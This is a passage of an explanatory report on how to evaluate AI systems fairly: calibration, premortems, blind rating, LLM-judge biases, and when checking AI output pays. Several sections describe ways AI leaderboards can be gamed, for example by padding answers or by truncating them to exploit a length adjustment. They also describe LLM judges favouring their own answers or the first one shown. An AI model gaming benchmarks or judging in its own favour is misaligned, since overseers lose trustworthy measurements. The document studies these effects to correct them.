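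Most of the evidence that practice and scoring help comes from fields other than AI. Weather forecasters, who learn every day whether it rained, give well-calibrated probabilities of rain. In a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock (2016) found that less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. Shaw and Nave's experiment is the closest test involving AI, but it didn't score people's probabilities.

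### Feedback on one's own habits and accuracy

People can also keep score of how they use AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people in Britain practise on ten fraction arithmetic problems and then take a six-question test without help. One group practised alone. The others had an assistant that offered guidance by default and gave the complete answer only on request.

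After each problem, half of the participants with the assistant received a short message that a language model wrote from their chat history. The message described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding on the next problem. Separately, half of the participants with the assistant earned fewer points for a correct answer when they had asked for more help.

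| | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Score on unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for effort | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

The feedback reduced requests for complete answers and improved test scores, while the points had no significant effect on either. Both benefits of feedback are uncertain because, although they were statistically significant in one-sided tests, their margins of error just reach zero. People with feedback also did about as well as those who had practised without AI, so the feedback may have prevented a loss from using AI rather than produced a gain.

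The feedback changed a habit but did not noticeably improve self-assessment. Before the test, participants predicted how many questions they would get right, and during it they rated their confidence in each answer. Maier and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in the accuracy of their predictions or in how well confidence tracked correct answers. Changing the habit may still be enough for an organisation if the habit is the problem. The experiment doesn't show whether such messages would help a reviewer catch an AI's errors, because participants were learning fractions from an assistant designed to give correct answers.

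Feedback on accuracy directly targets how people judge their own ability. Koch cites He, Kuiper and Gadiraju's finding that people who overrate themselves tend to ignore good AI advice. Their tutorial on people's own mistakes had no reliable effect overall. A single tutorial of four problems may be too short to teach people how good they are. It also gave everyone the same lesson, although some needed to become more confident and others less. Koch also cites a more encouraging finding by Ma and colleagues that people whose self-confidence was better calibrated relied on AI more sensibly.

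### Considering the opposite

A prediction can't be scored until the outcome is known, but an evaluator can argue against their own view before then. In an experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), students who strongly supported or opposed the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Students normally find the study that agrees with them more convincing and come away with stronger views. Asking them to be fair and unbiased did little to prevent this. Students were much less biased when they were told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study's methods the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

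Evaluators can apply the same question to evidence about an AI system. Suppose a vendor reports that its tool cut the time lawyers spent reviewing contracts by 40% in a trial with 12 volunteers:

1. Write down how convincing you find the trial and why.
2. Imagine that the same 12 volunteers had become 40% slower, and ask whether you would now dismiss the trial as too small or say that volunteers aren't typical.
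3. Apply any objection you have just thought of to the real result, and rate the trial again.

An evaluator who dislikes the product should do the same exercise, since an opponent of AI may accept a tiny trial that shows a slowdown. It's best to stop after two or three objections. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that asking people for many ways an event could have turned out differently can backfire, apparently because people who struggle to think of ten conclude there aren't many.

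The death-penalty experiment concerned political opinions, and the method seems untested on judgments of whole AI systems.

### Imagining the failure in advance

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem as a way to get people to voice doubts about a plan they have more or less agreed on. A team about to adopt an AI system could run one in half an hour:

1. The leader announces that it is a year later and the system has failed badly.
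2. Everybody spends a few minutes alone writing down why.
3. They take turns reading out one reason each until the lists run out.
4. The team picks the most plausible reasons and decides how to test for each one before signing the contract.

When people assume that the failure has already happened, they have permission to be negative, and having each person write alone stops the first speaker from setting the direction of the discussion. The method also seems to help people think of reasons for the failure. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people explained an event more fully when they were told that it had definitely happened than when they were told that it was only possible.

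Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic more than listing pros and cons did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. A premortem could make a team reject a good system as easily as a bad one, much as general warnings make people reject right answers along with wrong ones. The last step provides some protection against this, because a test can show that a fear is unfounded. No study appears to have tested premortems on decisions about AI.

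### Starting from how similar claims fared

People usually judge a claim by its details, such as how good the demonstration looked. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the inside view. Taking the outside view means looking at how similar cases turned out. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked students when they would finish their theses. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 56, though they presumably knew that large assignments tend to run late.

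To take the outside view of a vendor's claim, an evaluator lists comparable claims that have since been checked and uses the share that held up as the starting probability. The evaluator then adjusts it for whatever is unusual about the new claim, preferably by a modest amount and with a written reason. If six of the last ten comparable claims held up, the starting probability is 60%, and an evaluator who wants to say 90% would have to explain why this claim is so much more likely to hold up.

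The hard part of taking the outside view is choosing which group of past cases to use. The experts who predicted the result of METR's trial may have been taking this view. Becker and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which AI made programmers 21% and 56% faster, and the experts' forecasts of 38% and 39% fall between the two. But the programmers in those experiments did set tasks, some very simple, while METR's developers worked on large projects that they knew intimately. We don't know how the experts arrived at their forecasts, and nobody seems to have tested whether taking the outside view improves judgments of AI. The example at least shows that an evaluator should look for cases that match the intended use, even if only a handful do.

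### Catching undue scepticism

A group of past cases can also be too old. Someone who judged today's AI coding tools by METR's 2025 finding of a slowdown would be relying on evidence about models that developers have long since replaced. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues from the amount of code produced at Anthropic that coding agents alone have more than doubled its researchers' output. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree, but even a much smaller gain would make the 2025 finding a poor guide to current tools.

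The Forecasting Research Institute collects forecasts from specialists and from people with good forecasting records. In 2026 it reported that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert, too, was substantially underestimating AI progress. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and doing well on one doesn't prove that a product is useful. But anyone who had lowered those experts' forecasts to allow for hype would have been even further off.

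People who learn about a bias can overcorrect for it. In METR's survey, its own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group. METR leans towards the explanation that the staff knew about the 2025 trial and had adjusted their estimates closer to the truth, but it acknowledges that they may have adjusted too far or may do work that benefits less from AI.

The practices above can correct for this if people apply them to scepticism as well as enthusiasm. The sceptic in the scoring example did worse than the enthusiast. A team about to reject a system can run a premortem on that decision by imagining that a competitor adopted the system and is doing very well with it.

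However, an evaluator who keeps score will notice credulity much more readily than undue scepticism. If she accepts a bad system, its failures eventually show up, but if she rejects a good one, she usually never finds out, so her record will include few of the claims she doubted. She can fix this by picking a few rejected claims at random each year and testing them on a small scale.

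## Blind rating and fair comparison

An evaluator can hide whatever causes a bias, so that raters don't have to resist it. Raters who can't tell whether a doctor or a chatbot wrote an answer can't mark it down for coming from a chatbot. Exercises such as considering the opposite require people to resist the bias while they are judging, which is hard when they don't know what has influenced them.

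### How labels change ratings

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave 2,280 people the same answers to patients' questions about topics such as giving up smoking. Some participants read that a doctor had written the answers, some that an AI had, and some that a doctor and an AI had worked together. In fact, ChatGPT had drafted all of the answers and a doctor had edited them. People rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation in the first of two experiments. The joint label lowered ratings as much as the AI label did.

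In the second experiment, people also said they were less willing to follow advice from an AI. But when they could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers, 18.5% did so under the AI label and 19.3% under the doctor label. Labels may matter less than content. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found a nurse's advice more credible than an AI's, but it mattered more whether the advice matched their intuitions.

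Creative writing suffers a similar penalty. In 16 experiments with 27,491 people, Raj, Berg and Seamans found that readers rated a text lower when they believed that an AI had written it or helped to write it (*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*). Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* puts the average drop at 6.2% and quotes Berg as saying that nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced it.

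*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable penalty for an AI byline among 254 readers of very short stories. The average rating was 4.72 out of 7 under a human name and 4.52 under an AI's, a drop of about 4%, so the same small effect may have been present in a sample too small to confirm it. Stories with no author's name scored lowest, at 4.37, which doesn't fit a simple penalty. The label clearly changed how long readers thought a story had taken to write, typically about two and a half hours for a human author and six minutes for an AI.

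Careful thought may make the bias worse. *Where does the bias begin?* describes an art experiment in which the penalty for an AI label was about four times as large when people were encouraged to look for deep meaning (0.45 points compared with 0.11). If this holds for other kinds of work, asking raters to think harder is a poor substitute for hiding the label.

Knowing that an answer came from an AI can bias experts too. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors' answers to 150 questions on a health website with answers from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Three physicians who knew the source of each answer rated the AI's as less accurate and less complete. Six others who didn't know the source found no significant difference. Some of this contrast may reflect differences between the two groups of physicians. Physicians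 who knew that GPT-3 had written the answers also judged 44% of them to be low in accuracy, but the contrast suggests that blind raters might have given a lower figure.

LLM judges, which are large language models that score the outputs of AI systems, can have the same bias. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had 556 people and 13 LLM judges choose which of two passages better fitted a given style, such as Cockney or a sonnet. One passage came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a trivial incident in 99 ways, and GPT-4 wrote the other.

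| Labels on the passages | People choosing GPT-4's passage | LLM judges choosing GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the correct labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the LLM judges' choices by 34.3 points. The judges' bias persisted when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned this bias from people during training. Evaluators who replace human raters with an LLM judge still need to remove the labels.

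### Running a blind comparison

Suppose an insurer wants to know whether an AI system summarises claims as well as its staff do. A blind comparison would go as follows:

1. Give the staff and the system the same claims and the same instructions.
2. Remove names and giveaways, such as "As an AI model", from the summaries and their file names.
3. Put every summary into one template, with the same headings and a similar length. If rewriting is necessary, have someone who isn't a rater check that the content hasn't changed.
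4. Give each rater a random mixture of staff and AI summaries in random order.
5. Once the ratings are in, ask the raters to guess who wrote each summary.

The last step tests whether the blinding worked. If half the summaries came from each source, raters who couldn't tell them apart would guess the source of about 50 of 100 summaries correctly, and would get 60 or more right only about 3% of the time. A higher score is a warning, but doesn't prove the ratings are biased. Raters may recognise the AI's summaries because they are clearer or contain more mistakes, and hiding those differences would defeat the purpose of the comparison.

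One drawback of mixing AI and human text in a blind test is that raters may spend their time looking for signs of a machine. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes earlier research in which people distrusted AI-written text specifically when they believed it was mixed in with human writing. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians guessed the source of psychological advice no better than chance, yet they rated answers higher when they believed an expert had written them.

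Raters' guesses about the source don't necessarily spoil the comparison. If the guesses are unrelated to the truth, raters will wrongly suspect about as many human answers as they rightly suspect AI answers, so the penalty falls equally on both sources. Individual ratings become less reliable, but the difference between the averages remains fair. The clinicians may also have inferred the source from their opinion of the answer, assuming that the answers they liked came from experts.

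The insurer's raters may still disagree on what a good summary is, even when they don't know the source. The percentage of summaries they agree on can be misleading, because some agreement happens by chance. Two raters who each pass 80% of summaries at random will agree 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If two real raters with the same pass rate agree 75% of the time, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement.

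In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) recommends measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa when the same two raters sort every item into categories, and with Krippendorff's alpha when some ratings are missing or the number of raters varies. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools) and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance. He chose the papers by hand, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. High agreement isn't enough to show that ratings are unbiased, since raters who share a bias will agree with one another.

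### Length and format

Raters who don't know the source can still favour an answer for being long. This preference can affect rankings on AlpacaEval, an automated leaderboard. Each model answers 805 instructions, and an LLM judge compares every answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The model's score is its win rate, roughly the share of comparisons it wins.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. The baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time when it gave more detail but only 22.9% when it was concise. A developer could therefore raise a model's leaderboard rank by making it wordier.

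To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues used a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result:

P(win) = logistic(model + length + instruction)

The model term measures the model's quality relative to the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for how hard each instruction is. The length term depends on how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, and each extra word counts for less as the gap grows. The logistic function turns the total into a probability. After estimating the terms from past comparisons, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

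For example, suppose a model wins 64% of the time on a typical instruction. That corresponds to a total of about 0.58 inside the logistic function. If length accounts for 0.50 of this, the remaining 0.08 gives an adjusted win rate of about 52%.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise to detailed | Adjusted win rate, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
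| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% |

The adjustment worked very well for Mixtral and fairly well for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 2.1, the difference in score between concise and detailed answers shrank only from 15 points to 12, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grew slightly. Dubois and colleagues report a larger improvement because they measure the variation relative to each model's score, and the adjustment raised most of the scores. Some of the remaining difference may be deserved, since a detailed answer can be better as well as longer.

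An adjustment can also create new ways to cheat. The researchers cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to the answers' short length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting how much the regression could attribute to length reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the unadjusted rate.

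Human voters also reward length and formatting. On Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer before learning which model wrote which. In 2024 the site's researchers introduced "style control", which adds length and the number of headings, lists and bold passages to the regression behind the ratings. Of these, length had by far the largest effect. With style control applied, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

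After the adjustment for length, the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the improvement falls just short of statistical significance and the Arena ranking in that comparison was itself biased towards longer answers.

Confident wording is harder to deal with, because removing every "certainly" and "I'm not sure" before the rating also removes honest admissions of doubt, which are useful to the reader. It seems better to have raters judge the content without these phrases, then separately score how well the stated confidence matched whether the answers were right.

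### Order and self-preference in LLM judges

LLM judges often favour an answer because of its position. An evaluator can detect this by asking for each verdict twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. If the judge picks system A's answer both times, A wins. If it picks whichever answer comes first, the evaluator should record a tie.

The bias towards the first answer can be large enough to decide a comparison. If two systems are equally good, and a judge picks the first answer in 30% of pairs regardless of content and splits the other 70% evenly, a system whose answers always come first will win 65% of the pairs (30% plus half of 70%). Randomising the order, as AlpacaEval does, brings this back to 50% on average, but only judging each pair in both orders shows which verdicts to distrust. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on pairs of very similar answers and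 got the same verdict in both orders about 65% of the time. Such pairs are the hardest test of a judge, and newer models may be more consistent.

A model acting as judge may also favour its own answers. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same contests against GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, while the other two judges gave it 32.7% and 28.2%. Mistral Large also gave every other challenger a higher win rate than the other judges did, which explains part of that gap. Claude 3 Opus gave itself 43.3%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 40.4%, even though Claude 3 Opus gave the other three challengers lower win rates than GPT-4 Turbo did. All three judges ranked the models in the same order, so self-preference didn't change the ranking, but it could easily do so between two closely matched systems. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a developer with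 no model in the contest.

Even with these corrections, an LLM may be a poor judge of quality. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites work showing that the quality of LLM judges varies substantially from task to task, and that LLM reviews of scientific papers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty. Swapping the order won't reveal such a weakness, so the evaluator has to compare the judge's verdicts with those of qualified people on a sample of the actual task.

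### Comparing AI with people fairly

Whether an AI system appears better or worse than people depends on the task each was given. The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) argued that a difference in performance may not reflect a difference in underlying ability if people and machines worked under different constraints. For example, image classifiers sometimes label patterns that look like static as familiar objects. People wouldn't do this unprompted, but the classifier has to pick a label from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a similar choice, the participants picked the machine's label more often than chance would predict.

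People and models may also receive unequal instructions. Researchers had concluded that language models handled deeply nested sentences less reliably than people did. Andrew Lampinen, an AI researcher, pointed out that the people had received instructions and training that the models had not. When he gave large models a short prompt with examples, they did better than the people had.

The same applies to time and tools. If the AI can search the web, the people should be able to as well, unless the purpose is to compare the AI with people who can't. The human answers should also be typical of the work the AI would replace. The doctors in Shekar and colleagues' study had typed brief replies on a website, some full of spelling mistakes. Those replies are a fair comparison for advice on that website, but a poor one for what a doctor might say in an appointment.

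A system can also get the right answers by a shortcut. If it scores 80% on questions about a set of passages, an evaluator can hide the passages and ask the questions again. A score of 75% would mean it hardly needed the passages. People should take this control test too, because they may also be able to guess many of the answers.

Another natural mistake is to read human traits into an AI system that passes a human exam. Someone who passes a law exam can usually also follow a simple instruction or admit to not having read a document, but a system that passes may be unable to do either.

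The opposite mistake is to dismiss a system because it fails or succeeds in ways that people don't. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call this anthropocentric bias and distinguish two forms. The first is to treat any failure as proof that the system lacks an ability, even if something incidental caused the failure. For instance, language models have often miscounted the letters in a word, partly because they process text in chunks of several letters. This is weak evidence about whether they can write a good email to a client. The second is to dismiss a success because the system used a method that people don't. An unfamiliar method is a good reason to test the system on unusual cases, but if it passes those, the method alone is no reason to reject it.

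### Research ideas before and after testing

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, took most of these precautions. They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to write one idea each for a project on prompting language models. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics, with the same instructions, template and example. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and a member of the research team checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the human ideas from the AI ones were right 50% of the time.

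79 experts reviewed the proposals without knowing who had written them. They gave the AI's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. Overall scores were much closer, at 4.85 for the AI's ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas.

The comparison was still uneven in two ways. The AI's proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902, so length may have helped the AI. The system also generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic and submitted those it ranked highest, while 37 of the 49 researchers thought of their idea on the spot. They typically placed it around the top 43% of their past ideas. The study therefore compared the AI's top-ranked ideas with fairly ordinary ideas from experts. That is a reasonable way to find out which source produces better proposals at short notice, but it doesn't show that the AI can match experts at their best.

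Reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues used half the reviews to pick the best and worst ideas, the other half agreed only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The best LLM judge they tested agreed with the human reviewers 53.3% of the time.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested the quality of human and AI ideas by having 43 researchers carry out one each. They randomly assigned each researcher a human or an AI idea within that person's preferred topics. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on the work and wrote short papers, which 58 experts reviewed blind.

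| Average score (out of 10) | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, finished project | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI's ideas also ended up with lower scores, but that difference isn't statistically significant when each idea counts once. It becomes significant for excitement, effectiveness and the overall score if every review counts separately, which overstates the evidence because several reviews concern the same project. The experiment therefore shows that the AI's lead disappeared, but not that the human ideas were better.

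Unequal effort is a possible explanation, since people spent 94 hours on the average AI idea and 113 on the average human one. But reviewers rated the two groups' code equally highly and thought both groups had followed the original ideas about equally well. Six AI proposals also included studies with human participants, which the researchers carrying them out replaced with cheaper automatic tests. Leaving out those six didn't change the conclusions.

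The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. Those who read proposals often assumed that the method would work. Those who read the finished papers could see whether it had, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. The way the AI chose its ideas may also have contributed. A system that picks a few ideas from thousands by how good they look on paper will tend to pick some that look better than they are. The researchers didn't test this.

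The projects all concerned prompting, and the ideas came from a 2024 model, so the scores are weak evidence of what current systems can invent. The difficulty of judging a plan on paper is less likely to have changed. In most cases, an idea's score as a proposal only weakly predicted its score as a finished project, even though the reviewers were experts and didn't know which ideas came from AI. An evaluator choosing between AI and human plans could therefore learn more by carrying out a few randomly chosen plans from each group than by adding blind reviewers.

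## How much to check

Carrying out a plan is a thorough way to judge it, but each research idea in Si and colleagues' experiment took a person about 100 hours to carry out. Most checks are quicker and miss more errors. So someone has to decide which outputs to check, how thoroughly to check them, and how far to rely on the ones that pass.

### When a check pays

Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to summarise claims, and a reviewer can check each summary before anyone acts on it. The figures in this example are invented.

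| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that a summary is wrong | 10% |
| d | Detection rate: share of wrong summaries that the check catches | 70% |
| f | False alarm rate: share of right summaries that the check flags | 5% |
| L | Loss avoided by catching an error | £200 |
| c | Cost of one check | £5 |
| F | Cost of one false alarm | £20 |

A check is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × F

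The left side is the average loss that a check prevents, which is £14 here. The right side is the cost of the check plus the average cost of false alarms, or £5.90. Each check therefore saves the insurer about £8. Solving for p gives the error rate at which a check only just pays for itself:

(c + f × F) / (d × L + f × F) = 6/141, or about 4.3%

If the system is wrong less often than that, checking every summary costs more than it saves. A poor check can also lose money. With p still at 10%, a reviewer who catches only 20% of errors prevents an average loss of £4 per summary, but the check costs £5.90.

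Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) use a similar formula in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. It leaves out false alarms but includes the effort of redoing the work after finding an error and the chance of getting it wrong again. They illustrate it with a clinician who diagnosed 38 cases with and without AI. AI cut the average time per case by about a third. They estimate that the clinician spent over 90% of the remaining time checking and caught only 9% of the AI's errors. The 9% is based on a difference of one case. The AI alone got 14 cases entirely right, compared with 15 for the clinician using AI and 17 for the clinician working alone.

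The result also depends on whose loss L measures. If an error costs the insurer £200 but the reviewer only £20 in trouble, a £5 check is worthwhile for the insurer but not for her. Huang and colleagues show that workers in this position may sensibly skip checks that their employer would want. Other people can also suffer losses, so an organisation that counts only its own will check too little. *AI Debt* (2026), a preprint, argues that poorly checked AI output leaves judges, teachers, clients and colleagues to find and correct the errors.

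One check can also protect many people. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-generated teaching materials, recommends having a tutor check them before release rather than leaving the checking to students. Checking takes the least work per student on large courses, where a missed error can mislead everyone.

### What a passed check shows

A summary that passes a check may still be wrong. The probability is

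p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the share of all summaries that are wrong and pass, and the denominator is the share that pass. With the insurer's figures, this gives 0.03/0.885, so about 3.4% of the summaries that pass are wrong. The table shows the results for 1,000 summaries after one check and after a second.

| | Wrong summaries left | Right summaries left | Share wrong |
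|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After one check | 30 | 855 | 3.4% |
| After a second, independent check | 9 | 812 | 1.1% |
| After a second check that catches a fifth of what the first missed | 24 | 812 | 2.9% |

The first check flags 115 summaries, but 45 of them are right, so the insurer shouldn't just discard whatever it flags. The 3.4% error rate among the summaries that pass also depends on how often the system makes mistakes. If 30% of its summaries were wrong, the same check would leave about 12% wrong among those that passed. A vendor who says a person reviews every output has therefore told an evaluator little about how many errors remain.

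### Adding a second check

The third row of the table applies if the second check is as likely to catch an error the first check missed as any other error. In practice, both checks may miss the same errors, perhaps because two reviewers had the same training or two language models learned from similar text. These are called correlated errors, and the last row shows how little a second check may then add.

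A second check costs the insurer £5 for each of the 885 summaries that passed the first, plus about £855 for false alarms, for a total of about £5,280. It catches 21 errors if the checks are independent, or six if they aren't, so it saves money only if an error costs more than about £250 in the first case or £880 in the second. At £200 per error, the insurer should stop after one check.

Agreement between several AI systems can mislead for the same reason. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine AI workers that vote on an answer. In its harshest setting, each worker is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in one case in ten something misleads them all and each is wrong 90% of the time. A 5–4 majority is then wrong about 21% of the time and a 6–3 majority about 4%, but a unanimous vote is wrong about 24% of the time, because unanimity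 is often a sign that all the workers have been misled.

A verifier that stays reliable in the misleading cases would reduce the error rate of unanimous votes from 24% to 2%. One that always fails in those cases would raise it to about 26%. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) similarly warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to check AI creates false confidence when both have the same blind spots. A second check is more useful if it works differently from the first. For example, comparing a figure with the source document is more useful than asking another model whether it looks right.

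Automated checks also cost money and time. *Sherlock* (2025) found that adding a single AI verifier could multiply the running cost by up to 53 and the time taken by up to 29. You can save money by using a cheap check first and an expensive one only where the cheap one leaves doubt. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) explains that accepting fewer wrong answers and rejecting fewer right ones may require using the expensive check more often.

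### Checking a sample

An organisation that can't check everything can estimate the error rate from a sample. Suppose the insurer checks 60 randomly chosen summaries and finds no errors. If the true error rate were u, the chance of finding none would be (1 − u)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when u is about 4.9%. So the insurer can take about 4.9% as a 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate.

A shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95% limit at about 3/n after n checks without an error. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that nobody in a trial had. Replacing the 5% with 1% gives 99% confidence and raises the limit for 60 error-free checks to 7.4%. A single error among the 60 would raise the 95% limit to 7.7%.

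The rule assumes that the check catches every error. If the insurer's reviewer catches only 70% of errors, 60 clean checks give a limit of about 7%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that reports no harm to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for it. The answers used for checking can also be wrong. In a test of AI on financial documents, Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, found a mistake in an answer key that had caused correct answers from two models to be marked wrong. Every automatic check had missed the mistake, and it was noticed only because one result looked implausible.

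The 60 summaries must also be a random sample of the ones the insurer will use. A vendor's chosen examples may be unusually easy, and the first 60 in the queue may all concern the same kind of claim. Even a balanced set of test questions can mislead. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares an AI system to a bridge with equal numbers of safe two-metre spans and dangerous eight-metre ones. The average span is five metres, but the dangerous spans make up 80% of the distance people cross. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, also by Gans (2026), argues that a system does worse in use than on a benchmark when an organisation's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst.

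Rare but severe errors need separate treatment, because a small sample will usually miss them. If one summary in 1,000 contains a severe error, 60 random checks have a 94% chance of finding none. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 checks with no severe errors. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a painkiller study, calculated that even if none of 1,250 patients developed liver problems, this would only show that the risk was below 2.4 in 1,000.

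Rare errors can still matter more than common ones. A £100,000 mistake in one of every 1,000 summaries costs an average of £100 per summary, compared with £20 for the ordinary errors in the example. The insurer should list the mistakes it can't afford, such as approving a very large false claim, and check every case where one could occur. It can also limit the damage, for example by capping the payments that staff can approve from a summary alone.

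The estimate no longer applies after a model update, because the 60 clean checks describe one version of the system, with one set of instructions and one mix of work. A new version may make more errors or fewer, so the insurer needs a new sample before relying on it. Ahuja lists stable behaviour across model versions among the requirements for using AI in a regulated firm, but didn't measure it.

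### Deterring false claims

Audits can also discourage people from making false claims. The theory of inspection games, a branch of game theory, studies an inspector who can't inspect everything and someone who may break the rules. Suppose a seller gains G = 10 by overstating a product's accuracy, but ends up P = 40 worse off if an audit exposes the claim. An evaluator audits a share a of claims, and each audit of a false claim exposes it with probability d = 80%. Overstating no longer pays when

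a × d × P > (1 − a × d) × G, or a > G / [d × (G + P)]

This gives 10/(0.8 × 50), so the evaluator must audit more than 25% of claims. The 40 is the seller's loss after giving up the gain. If the seller kept the 10 and paid a penalty of 40, the net loss would be 30 and the threshold would rise to about 31%.

Larger penalties allow fewer audits. With a loss of 190, the threshold falls to about 6%. Less reliable audits must be more frequent, and if they expose only 20% of false claims, even auditing every claim won't deter this seller. The calculation also assumes that the seller knows the audit rate but can't predict which claims the evaluator will choose, and it doesn't account for honest mistakes.

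The same reasoning applies to people who are supposed to check AI output. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because court sanctions have made skipping the check worse for them than doing it. But sanctions don't always prevent errors. In Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey describes an emergency motion from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained fabricated citations, which opposing counsel found.

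### A tiered rule

Most organisations can't work out these formulas for every output, but they can sort outputs by the three things that determine the answer. The stakes set the loss L. Reversibility lowers L if someone notices the error in time to undo it. Checkability covers the cost of a check and its detection rate.

| Outputs | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are cheap and easy to undo | Internal meeting notes | Check a random sample, and take a new one after every update |
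| Errors are costly but reversible, and a cheap check exists | Figures copied from a document into a database | Check every output cheaply, then fully check the doubtful ones and a random sample of the rest |
| Errors are severe or irreversible, and a good check exists | Court filings, large payments | Fully check every output before use, and add a second check of a different kind if the formula justifies it |
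| Errors are severe or irreversible, and no good check exists | A plan to close a factory | Don't act on the output alone; have qualified people do the work, or try the plan on a small scale first |

Some outputs fall between these groups, such as a long report whose errors are costly but reversible and take hours to find. For these, the organisation can estimate the net saving per hour of checking and start with the outputs that have the highest saving. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* shows that, in its model, this order is best when every check costs the same.

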